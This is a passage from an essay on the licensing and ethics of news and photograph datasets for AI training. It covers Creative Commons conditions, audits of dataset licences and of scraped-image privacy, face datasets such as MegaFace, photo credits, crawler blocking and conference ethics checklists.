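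Suppose instead that four non-profit newsrooms have covered the bridge closure and licensed their reports under BY, BY-SA, BY-NC-SA and BY-ND. A builder can publish all four in one dataset as separate records. Because the builder has not blended or rewritten the reports, SA does not extend to the other records and ND does not prevent publication. Each record must keep its own credit and licence. A company can then filter out the BY-NC-SA report before using the rest.

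The licences begin to matter when the builder changes the text, for example by translating the reports into Spanish. The translation of the BY report can carry any of the six licences, but the translations of the BY-SA and BY-NC-SA reports must keep the licences of their originals. The builder may translate the BY-ND report for private study but may not publish the translation.

Blending passages from two reports into a single background article is more restrictive still:

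| Reports blended | May the builder publish the result? | Licence on the result |
|---|---|---|
| BY and BY-SA | Yes | BY-SA |
| BY and BY-NC-SA | Yes | BY-NC-SA |
| BY-SA and BY-NC-SA | No | Each report requires its own licence |
| BY-ND and any other | No | ND forbids sharing the blend |

A builder who blends BY-SA and BY-NC-SA reports cannot safely release the result under the stricter licence, BY-NC-SA, because that would add a commercial ban that the BY-SA newsroom did not allow. The builder can avoid the problem by taking only the facts from the reports and writing the background in new words, since that creates no adaptation.

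The European database right complicates even a simple collection. If a builder holds that right in a new database containing all or a substantial part of an SA-licensed one, the new database counts as an adaptation under version 4.0 of the licences, though its individual contents do not. A Hamburg team that merged a complete BY-SA news database with a complete BY-NC-SA one could therefore find that no single licence satisfies both. A Chicago team would probably not have this problem, because American law has no such right.

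Popek, Ojha and You (2026), in *MIDAL*, faced a similar mixture of licences outside the news. They collected 2,020 mathematical images with descriptions, mostly from open textbooks under various Creative Commons licences, and released the dataset as BY-NC-SA. That label does not replace the textbooks' own licences, and it would be the wrong licence for altered BY-SA material. But they recorded the source and web address of each image they collected. They also got permission from OpenStax, a textbook publisher that requires it for training language models on its books.

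### Wikinews and Voice of America

Dataset builders can publish some news without negotiating permission. For *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) assembled 2,281 interviews, court arguments and other conversations to train programs that ask people questions. They used only archives with public-domain or Creative Commons material. For journalism, they took 73 interviews from Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, and 56 from Wikinews, a volunteer-written news site run by the Wikimedia Foundation. They list Wikinews as CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone, including companies, reuse its text if they give credit.

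De Lima and Yang treat everything on Voice of America as public domain because Congress funds it. That is too broad, because Voice of America also publishes agency photographs that are still under copyright. A dataset builder should leave out anything with an agency credit. Photographs on Wikinews need a separate check because they carry their own licences.

The two sources supplied only about 1.2% of YIELD's tokens, but Voice of America could supply more material for a captioning dataset. Its archive is far larger than those 73 interviews, and it has published in more than 40 languages, including Urdu, Indonesian and Chinese, which are also in MUNIChus.

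YIELD was a careful project, but its licence label is wrong for part of its data. Its builders released the whole dataset as CC BY 4.0, although their own list gives the Supreme Court transcripts from the Oyez archive as CC BY-NC 4.0. Those 621 transcripts account for about 29% of the tokens. A company that trusted the dataset's label could use them commercially without Oyez's permission. The practical risk may be low, since the justices are federal employees and their official words have no US copyright. A licence field on every record would have prevented the mistake.

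### When the conditions apply to training

Creative Commons gives AI developers two kinds of advice. The cautious kind tells them how to respect every condition, even where the law may not require it. The legal kind starts by asking whether training needs the owner's permission at all. If an exception covers it, the conditions fall away. If not, they apply at different moments, as a primer from Creative Commons explains:

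| Condition | Cautious practice | When the licence requires compliance, if permission is needed |
|---|---|---|
| BY | Link to the source of the training dataset | When someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation |
| SA | Release models and outputs based on the work under the same licence | When someone publicly shares an adaptation |
| NC | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying to sharing the model | For every use that needs permission |
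| ND | Leave the work out of the training data | When someone publicly shares an adaptation |

NC is therefore the only condition that can stop a developer from training in private, and its effect varies by country. A British company that trains on BY-NC news probably infringes copyright, because no mining exception covers it, but it could train on BY news. An American company can ignore the NC condition if its training is fair use. A Hamburg university can rely on the German research exception for its copying, but must check the licences before publishing the files.

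Many academics dislike the fact that a Creative Commons licence cannot restrict fair use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Can a CC License Constrain Fair Use or Other Copyright Limitations* (2025) describes authors who thought BY-NC would keep companies from training on their work. It would not if the training is fair use, because the licence can only add to the permissions the law already gives. Creative Commons (2025) adds that a stricter licence may prevent reuse the author would welcome, such as translation, without keeping AI developers out.

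In its *CC License Guidance*, Creative Commons reaches the same conclusion and concedes that the only sure way to keep a work out of AI is not to share it. It announced the guidance on 3 September 2026 in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem*, along with plans for CC Signals, a way for people to state how they expect AI developers to use their work.

The University of Aberdeen's *Creative Commons Licenses and GenAI* gives authors nearly the opposite advice. It suggests they assume that training needs permission, because if it doesn't, their choice of licence makes no difference. This seems the better advice for a British newsroom worried about commercial developers. Creative Commons writes for a worldwide audience, and its warning that restrictive licences offer little protection against AI is more accurate for the United States than for Britain.

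A licence also does not cancel other agreements, such as a website's terms. Creative Commons' *Content mining* warns that these terms may restrict mining even when the licence allows it. Creative Commons strongly discourages owners from adding such restrictions but cannot stop them.

### Whether a model is an adaptation

The share-alike and no-derivatives conditions apply to a published model only if the model is an adaptation of the articles or photographs it was trained on. The licence defines an adaptation as material "derived from or based upon" the work, in which someone has altered or transformed the work in a way that needs permission. A model fits the first part of this definition fairly well, but whether it fits the second depends on whether the work is still in the model in some form.

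People who want share-alike clauses to apply to models have a reasonable concern. In a University of Amsterdam study, Szkalej and Senftleben note that many shared-knowledge projects rely on these clauses to prevent misappropriation. If a company can train on BY-SA articles and keep the resulting model closed, the clauses no longer serve that purpose.

The opposing argument is that a model usually keeps patterns, not articles. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) states that developers do not generally design models to store expressive content, though memorisation can occur. According to the Creative Commons primer, the only way to detect memorisation at present is to find outputs substantially similar to the original. The Munich and London judgments fit this approach, since the Munich court found song lyrics in a model and the London court found no photographs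 in one.

The MUNIChus team trained Aya-vision-8b, a general-purpose model, on BBC captions and tested it on captions held back from training. Its score for matching the wording of the published captions rose from 17.4 to 56.3. The model had evidently learned how the BBC writes captions, and copyright does not protect a house style. The model may also have memorised some captions, and the team would have to test it on the training examples to find out. If the published model did contain memorised captions, the team would need the owners' permission to distribute it, whatever licence the team chose.

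If every model counted as an adaptation of all its training data, nobody could publish a model trained on both the BY-SA and the BY-NC-SA report about the bridge, and a single BY-ND report would block any release. This rule would fall hardest on universities that publish their models, while a company that let people use its model only through a website would mostly escape, because it never shares the model itself. Memorisation therefore seems the better test, although it leaves developers unsure of their legal position. A team that trains on news under one SA licence can avoid the question by releasing the model under the same licence.

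### Crediting thousands of articles and photographs

The licences allow credit "in any reasonable manner", including a link to a page with the required information. A dataset builder can give this credit by storing the creator, the credit line, the licence and its version, the source address and any changes with each record. At a generous 200 characters per record, the credits for all 154,307 images in MUNIChus would take up only about 31 megabytes.

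The MUNIChus team provides a link to the original article for each record. The link is useful, but it does not name the photographer, and the BBC warns that linked pages may change or disappear. Crediting creators in a model's answers is much harder. The University of Aberdeen points out that hundreds of thousands of works may contribute to one sentence from ChatGPT. Creative Commons accepts a link to the training dataset instead of individual credits, but asks for a link to a particular work if the system retrieved it to write the answer.

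In the United States, a dataset builder may have to preserve credits even when no Creative Commons licence is involved. The Copyright Act prohibits intentionally removing copyright management information, such as bylines, photo credits and copyright notices, without the owner's authority, and distributing copies knowing that someone has removed it. Both prohibitions apply only if the person knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will enable or conceal infringement.

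Ordinary data cleaning can unintentionally remove credits and copyright notices. A program that extracts the main text of a news page usually drops the byline and the copyright notice as clutter. Cropping a photograph can cut off a credit in the corner, where the BBC says its picture credits often appear. Shrinking the photograph may make the credit unreadable.

According to PayAuthors, the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft argued in their October 2026 brief that OpenAI's content extractors were designed to strip copyright management information. The court has not ruled on this. OpenAI might answer that extractors discard bylines to produce cleaner text. Extractors do make crude mistakes, such as the lost opening paragraphs that Tran and colleagues found in GoodNews. Such mistakes would help to rebut a claim of intent, but they do not explain why a developer who noticed the missing credits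 did not restore them.

In earlier cases involving similar claims, one Manhattan judge dismissed a suit by the news site Raw Story in November 2024 because the site had not shown that the removal harmed it. Another let The Intercept's claim against OpenAI proceed.

Damages for stripping credits from pictures run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If each picture counted as a separate violation, stripping the credits from as many pictures as MUNIChus contains could cost about $386 million even at the minimum rate. A nonprofit university can avoid paying if it proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was breaking this rule, but keeping the credits is much easier.

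Some dataset builders discard marked material. *DialogCC* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2022) started with 2.8 million captioned web images and kept 692,292 after removing watermarked pictures, captions with phrases such as "royalty free", and captions that matched their pictures poorly. This avoids stripping credits from the pictures that remain. But the lack of a mark does not make a photograph free to use, and the owners of the remaining pictures are harder to identify.

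### What audits of dataset licences have found

Wu and colleagues examined 238 papers that introduced datasets at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2023. Of these, 136 used data that someone else had already produced. The most common licences were:

| Licence | Papers |
|---|---|
| CC BY | 61 |
| CC BY-NC-SA | 40 |
| MIT (a software licence) | 24 |
| CC BY-NC | 23 |
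| CC BY-SA | 16 |
| Apache 2.0 (a software licence) | 10 |

Seventy-two papers used a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. The audit found no explicit licence for 36, although the paper's table of licences puts the number at 30. Licence information appeared in an appendix or supplement for 160 papers, in the main text for 54, and on the site that hosted the data for 16, so a researcher who reads only the paper could easily miss the terms.

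These figures show only which licences the builders stated, not whether they had the right to grant them. They also come from a prominent conference, so licensing practice elsewhere may be worse. An earlier audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, covered more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time.

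Wu and colleagues also describe a team that chose its sources by licence from the start. When it collected recordings from Vimeo and the Internet Archive, it kept only those under CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0, a tool owners use to give up their copyright. The same filter would leave two of the four reports about the bridge, and anyone could download and reuse both, commercially or not.

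## What is owed to journalists, photographers and the people pictured

A photographer who puts a Creative Commons licence on a picture gives permission as its copyright owner, but cannot consent for the people in it. Copyright and contract law protect whoever owns the picture or runs the website, so a dataset builder can comply with both and still wrong a resident photographed beside a bridge, or a staff photographer whose newspaper holds the rights. Some of the remaining duties take almost no effort to meet, but others, such as asking everyone in a news archive for consent, would hinder research far more than they would protect anyone.

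### Face datasets built from other people's pictures

In 2015 researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace, a dataset for testing face recognition, from photographs on Flickr. Harvey (2021), in *MegaFace*, counted 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people in about 3.3 million photographs. Every photograph had a Creative Commons licence that required credit, and the dataset gave none. About 69% of the licences also forbade commercial use.

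The University of Washington made people accept terms that called them "the Researcher" before they could download MegaFace. Harvey nevertheless found requests for it from Europol, the Turkish police and Hoan Ton-That, the head of the face-recognition company Clearview AI. These requests do not prove that the university sent the files, but The New York Times reported thousands of downloads by companies and government agencies. The university stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020. By then other groups had built new datasets from it, including one for recognising faces in low-resolution images such as CCTV footage.

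MegaFace also contained photographs of children. According to the Times investigation, reprinted in IGPA's *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, this mattered to the researchers because face recognition tends to work poorly on young people. IBM also had a respectable aim for Diversity in Faces, which it built to make face recognition fairer. Harvey's *Creative Commons Biometrics* recounts that the dataset used over a million people's faces and led to a class action against IBM. The filmmaker Brett Gaylor found his honeymoon photographs in both datasets.

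In April 2017 a developer, Stuart Colianni, scraped 40,000 profile pictures from Tinder to train a program to tell male faces from female ones. He posted them on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform, under CC0, which waives copyright. HuffPost's *Massive Tinder Photo Grab Is Latest Scary Warning* (2017) reports about 300 downloads before he took them down at Tinder's request. His scraping program stayed online, according to Naked Security's *Tinder orders researcher to remove dataset of 40,000 profile pictures*. Colianni had no copyright in the pictures to waive, and even a valid CC0 notice would not have meant that the users consented. At Cambridge, Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, has students work out who might be accountable for the scrape. Colianni is the obvious candidate, but Tinder had exposed the pictures, Kaggle hosted them, and other people downloaded them.

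Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from public web pages and sold police a tool that matches a stranger's face to those photographs. European regulators applied their privacy law to it although it is an American company, and in 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million. Clearview lists news media among its sources, so a news photograph whose caption names a protester can be used to identify them, just as a profile picture can.

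### The CommonPool audit

The best evidence of what scraped pictures reveal about people comes from *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of CommonPool. CommonPool is a list of 12.8 billion image addresses with captions, which academic researchers drew from Common Crawl and released in 2023. They meant it for academic research but released it under a CC BY licence, which allows commercial use. By the time of the audit, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2 million times.

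Hong and colleagues downloaded a random thousandth of the dataset, 12.8 million entries, in April 2025. They used software to flag possible personal information in the captions and in any text inside the pictures, then checked the flagged items by hand because the software made many mistakes. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates. They also matched 168 résumés to real people with online profiles, and estimate from this that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 such résumés.

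News sites contributed some of the most sensitive captions. Of the 22 captions the team found that gave a person's full name and sexual orientation, eight came from news sites, as did about 36% of the 42 that linked a name to a religion. In one example, which the team disguised to protect the people involved, a school student had given an interview and sent in a photograph of a couple at a queer event. Another picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and illness in the caption. The family may well have agreed to an article about the illness, but that would not mean they had agreed to the picture's use in a training set.

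These counts are small, but they are minimums, because the searches used only English keywords and missed anything the software did not flag. Eight captions multiplied by a thousand would still suggest several thousand in the full dataset.

CommonPool's builders tried to protect people by blurring faces. Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector on 100,000 pictures and checked by hand the 1,445 in which only the second detector had found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people. They estimate that the full dataset has at least 100 million pictures with unblurred faces. Most of those faces are under 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognise. The faces that the original detector missed tended to be darker in the picture and to look younger than those it found. Users can switch the blurring off, and anyone can use the blurring coordinates to find faces.

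Releasing only links protected the people pictured less than it might seem, because the captions stayed in the dataset after links stopped working. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links had failed, about a fifth of them because the site refused access. If a newspaper removes a photograph of a child, a news dataset that stores captions as text will still contain any caption that names the child.

### Whether newsworthiness carries over to a dataset

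When someone objects to a picture of a protest or a court hearing, a newspaper can reasonably answer that the public has an interest in seeing it. A dataset builder may want to give the same answer, since an editor has already judged the picture fit to publish and readers can still find it in the newspaper's archive.

Privacy scholars argue that people still have an interest in pictures of themselves after publication. Hong and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. They also cite "practical obscurity", the protection people get when information about them is public but scattered and hard to find. A bystander pictured in a local paper in 2009 has this protection until someone puts the picture in a searchable collection with the bystander's name attached.

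A dataset builder can rely on only some of the legal justifications available to a newspaper. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers published information about identifiable people. It lets member states relax its rules for journalism, but copying a million news pictures does not by itself make someone a journalist. The regulation gives extra protection to details such as health, religion and sexual orientation. It relaxes that protection where people have "manifestly made public" the details themselves, but not where a reporter published them. A university can rely on a separate exception for research if it has proper safeguards. Where writing to everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can instead post a public notice with an address for removal requests, as LAION did.

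American state laws favour news material more. California's privacy statute, which covers larger businesses, exempts information from "widely distributed media", and Hong and colleagues accept that this was meant for traditional journalism. But the exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without people's knowledge. A company that used Tran and colleagues' method of turning each face into 512 numbers might therefore lose the exemption for those numbers.

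Hong and colleagues want legislators to end the exemption for data scraped on a large scale, unless the person pictured knowingly allowed unrestricted reuse and the website's terms permitted scraping. Almost no news photograph of a bystander would meet both conditions. Their proposal targets companies that train on data indiscriminately, but in a state such as Oregon, whose law also covers non-profits, it could stop a research group from studying how newspapers portray people the police have shot.

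How the pictures are used seems a better test of what is owed than where they came from. A study of how newspapers photograph protests needs the pictures for much the same reason the newspapers published them, while face recognition uses them only as samples of faces. Labeled Faces in the Wild, for years a standard test of face recognition, came from news photographs and their captions. Columbia University gives its size as 13,233 images of 5,749 people, or about two each, so it included many people who had been in the news only briefly. Columbia's own PubFig dataset, by contrast, contains 58,797 images of 200 people.

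Restricting a dataset to public figures helps only if its builders check who is in it. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, with about 10 million images of 100,000 people, was supposed to contain only celebrities. According to SiliconANGLE, a researcher also found journalists, activists and academics in it, and two Chinese companies that have supplied face recognition to their government used the dataset. Roberts (2019) reports in *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy* that Microsoft quietly deleted the dataset after the Financial Times raised these problems.

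News captioning falls between these uses. Tran and colleagues' model takes names from the article next to the picture, so it does not have to recognise a stranger. But their dataset contains several hundred thousand faces beside names, which the builder of a face-recognition system would want. That potential use is a stronger reason to control access to the dataset than anything their own model does.

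Asking everyone pictured for consent would take too much work. About 57% of the images in NYTimes800k, or about 450,000 pictures, contain faces. Finding and writing to the people in them would take one researcher about 19 years, assuming only one person per picture and five minutes for each. Requiring consent would also bias the dataset, because a minister caught in a scandal could refuse while other people in the news agreed. Deleting names has drawbacks too. It prevents research on how captions identify people, and Hong and colleagues cite work suggesting that models may memorise any personal information the clean-up misses.

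Easier measures would protect the people most at risk. A builder can remove pictures of children, hospital patients and people accused of minor crimes, using the captions to find most of them. CommonPool's builders found that blurring faces barely affected the performance of general image-and-text models, so a project that does not need to know who is pictured has little reason to keep faces visible. Anyone who asks in writing for removal should get it, because one record in 790,000 will not change a finding. When a person found their own medical images through LAION's dataset, LAION told them that the website hosting the images was responsible. That was a poor answer, since LAION could have deleted the link and the description.

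Dataset builders should also adopt the changes a newspaper later makes to its stories. The Boston Globe, for example, lets people ask it to update or anonymise old stories about them. An archive scraped before such a change will still link a name to an old arrest unless its builder rechecks the live pages and updates its copy.

### Credit, payment and risk

American law restricts removing photo credits in some circumstances, but photographers have an ethical claim to credit even where it does not, and keeping the credit adds only a few characters to each record. Staff photographers usually don't own the copyright, so the credit may be all that connects them to their work. For freelancers, it is also how new editors find them.

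Builders should be more careful with the data that cameras store in picture files, keeping the photographer's name but deleting the location coordinates. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 CommonPool images with location tags and found precise coordinates in 28.6% of them. About 6% of those also included a full name. A photographer who met a source at home may have recorded the address without noticing.

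Payment is harder. In his essay for the John S. Knight Journalism Fellowships, David Carson compares AI companies to vampires that will drain news organisations of their content and leave them close to bankruptcy. He quotes the journalist Courtney Radsch, who argues that publishers have more leverage than they realise because AI models become useless without a steady supply of new human-made information. But publishers can use that leverage only if they can withhold their work, so a free download of a million news photographs weakens their position even if the students who posted it earned nothing.

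Robert Cohen photographed a man throwing a tear-gas canister during street clashes between police and protesters in Ferguson, and ChatGPT closely imitated the picture for Carson. The county charged the man over the incident about a year later. Both men took risks that whoever copied the picture did not. Paying a licence fee to the newspaper would recognise some of Cohen's risk, if any of the money reached him, but none of the risk taken by the man in the picture. Carson notes that publishers disclose little about their AI deals, so outsiders cannot easily tell who benefits.

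The case for payment is strongest where a company profits or where the owner already sells licences for the same use. A doctoral student who keeps a private corpus to study captions barely reduces a newsroom's income, and a fee for each picture could end the project. But researchers do pay other people who contribute to datasets. NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics* requires authors to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, so under the code someone who spends a minute labelling Cohen's photograph must be paid, but Cohen need not be. A budget that covers annotators could reasonably include licence fees for the pictures, at least when a photographer or small paper asks for them.

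Carson also recommends Content Credentials, information attached to an image file that records its origin and can include a request not to train on it. He admits the request will not stop anyone determined to ignore it. Resizing software may delete the request by accident, so a builder should read it before processing the file.

### What readers may lose when newspapers block crawlers

Publishers who refuse AI crawlers may harm the public if less reliable sites admit them. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites exclude these crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do, and that popularity does not fully explain the gap. Of 14 misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most popular sites, ten did not fully restrict any AI crawler.

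Misinformation sites state far fewer refusals than reputable sites, but the gap is narrower for refusals that sites enforce. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also sent requests to the sites' home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers and recorded which servers turned them away. For ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites did so. For Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%.

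Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied about 15,200 websites whose audiences earlier researchers had placed on a political scale, based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared the sites' links on Twitter. In 2025, 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience excluded OpenAI's training crawler, compared with about 7% of sites at either end of the scale. In September 2022, before OpenAI announced that crawler, balanced and partisan sites excluded Common Crawl's crawler at nearly the same rate, 2.6% and 3.0%.

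Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then examined FineWeb, a cleaned English collection made from Common Crawl for training language models. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, while the share from news sources rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They do not claim that blocking caused either change, and Common Crawl's choice of pages or FineWeb's filters could also have contributed. In their discussion they give much larger increases for partisan sites, 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right, but do not reconcile these with the 3.3-point rise, so the smaller figure is safer to use. The share of text scoring high for educational value grew slightly, from 8.3% to 9.7%.

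There is suggestive evidence of a political shift but none of a general decline in quality. A shift could still matter. In the partisan text sampled, the words that most distinguished sentences about immigrants included "detention" on the left and "illegal" on the right. A model trained on more text from both sides and less of other kinds may answer questions about immigration differently.

Concern about the political balance of language models does not justify ignoring refusals. Developers can license news, as OpenAI has done with several papers that exclude its rivals, or give partisan sites less weight when they sample their training data, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest. Licences favour rich companies, so refusals will hurt universities and small developers most. But one captioning dataset will not change that balance, so its builder cannot cite the concern to justify scraping a newspaper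 that has refused.

Research about the press is different, because a newspaper should not have a veto over its critics. Desai and Riedl give the example of a researcher who suspects The New York Times of slanted reporting. EU law already overrides a publisher's refusal for research organisations, and the same reasoning applies ethically when the copies stay private. Many publishers wrote their rules to stop unpaid commercial use, so a university group can respect the main purpose of a refusal by not releasing the files, even if it does not follow it exactly.

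### What conferences check

Conferences can influence dataset builders directly, since most academic builders want to publish a paper. Authors who submit to the main conferences on computational linguistics must complete ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*. The checklist and NeurIPS's code overlap but leave different gaps:

| Matter | ACL Rolling Review | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
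| Scraped websites | State the source's copyright and terms, and justify any use without consent | Respect the licences of datasets; nothing specific on websites' terms |
| Personal information | Explain how the team checked for it and protected people | Minimise it unless people gave informed consent |
| Consent | Discuss whether and how the team obtained it | Ask for it, or explain why that was not possible |
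| Withdrawn datasets | No specific question | Do not use them, except to audit or criticise them |
| Pay | Report what annotators received | Pay crowdworkers at least the minimum wage |

The ACL rules are stricter about disclosure than about conduct. Authors may answer "No" to any question if they give a reason, and that answer alone is not grounds for rejection. A paper can be rejected without review if its authors systematically leave out the explanations. Accepting a "No" with a reason is sensible for consent, which a news project usually cannot obtain, but the rules give reviewers little reason to compare a newspaper's terms with what the authors wrote. The MUNIChus team's statement that its scraping complied with the BBC's terms would answer the question about sources, whether or not the statement was true.

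The question about consent is also easy to miss because it appears under a heading about annotators and human participants. It covers people whose data the researchers are "using/curating", but a team that only scraped web pages may skip the whole part. University ethics boards often do not examine consent either. Hong and colleagues' board decided that their audit was not research on human subjects because the data came from the web, although they were reading strangers' résumés.

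NeurIPS can reject a paper that violates its code, but it describes the norms of copyright and fair use in machine learning as "still evolving". Its rule on withdrawn datasets is more useful because it lets the removal of a dataset such as MS-Celeb-1M affect later research. NeurIPS asks authors to confirm with a dataset's creators that it is still available and refers them to a list of deprecated datasets, so the rule can cover even a dataset withdrawn quietly, as Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M.

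One NeurIPS rule makes it harder for builders of photograph datasets to protect photographers and the people pictured. NeurIPS's *2025 Datasets and Benchmarks FAQ* (2025) required authors in the track for new datasets to make their data public by the deadline for the final paper. It allowed gated access only where the public good required it, as with sensitive medical records, and only if a large section of the public could qualify quickly. Authors who used a gate for other reasons risked rejection without review. The rule helps other scientists check results. But a team that wanted a gate to protect news photographers' licence income would probably not have qualified, and one that wanted to protect the people pictured would have had to persuade the organisers that a face beside a name is sensitive enough.
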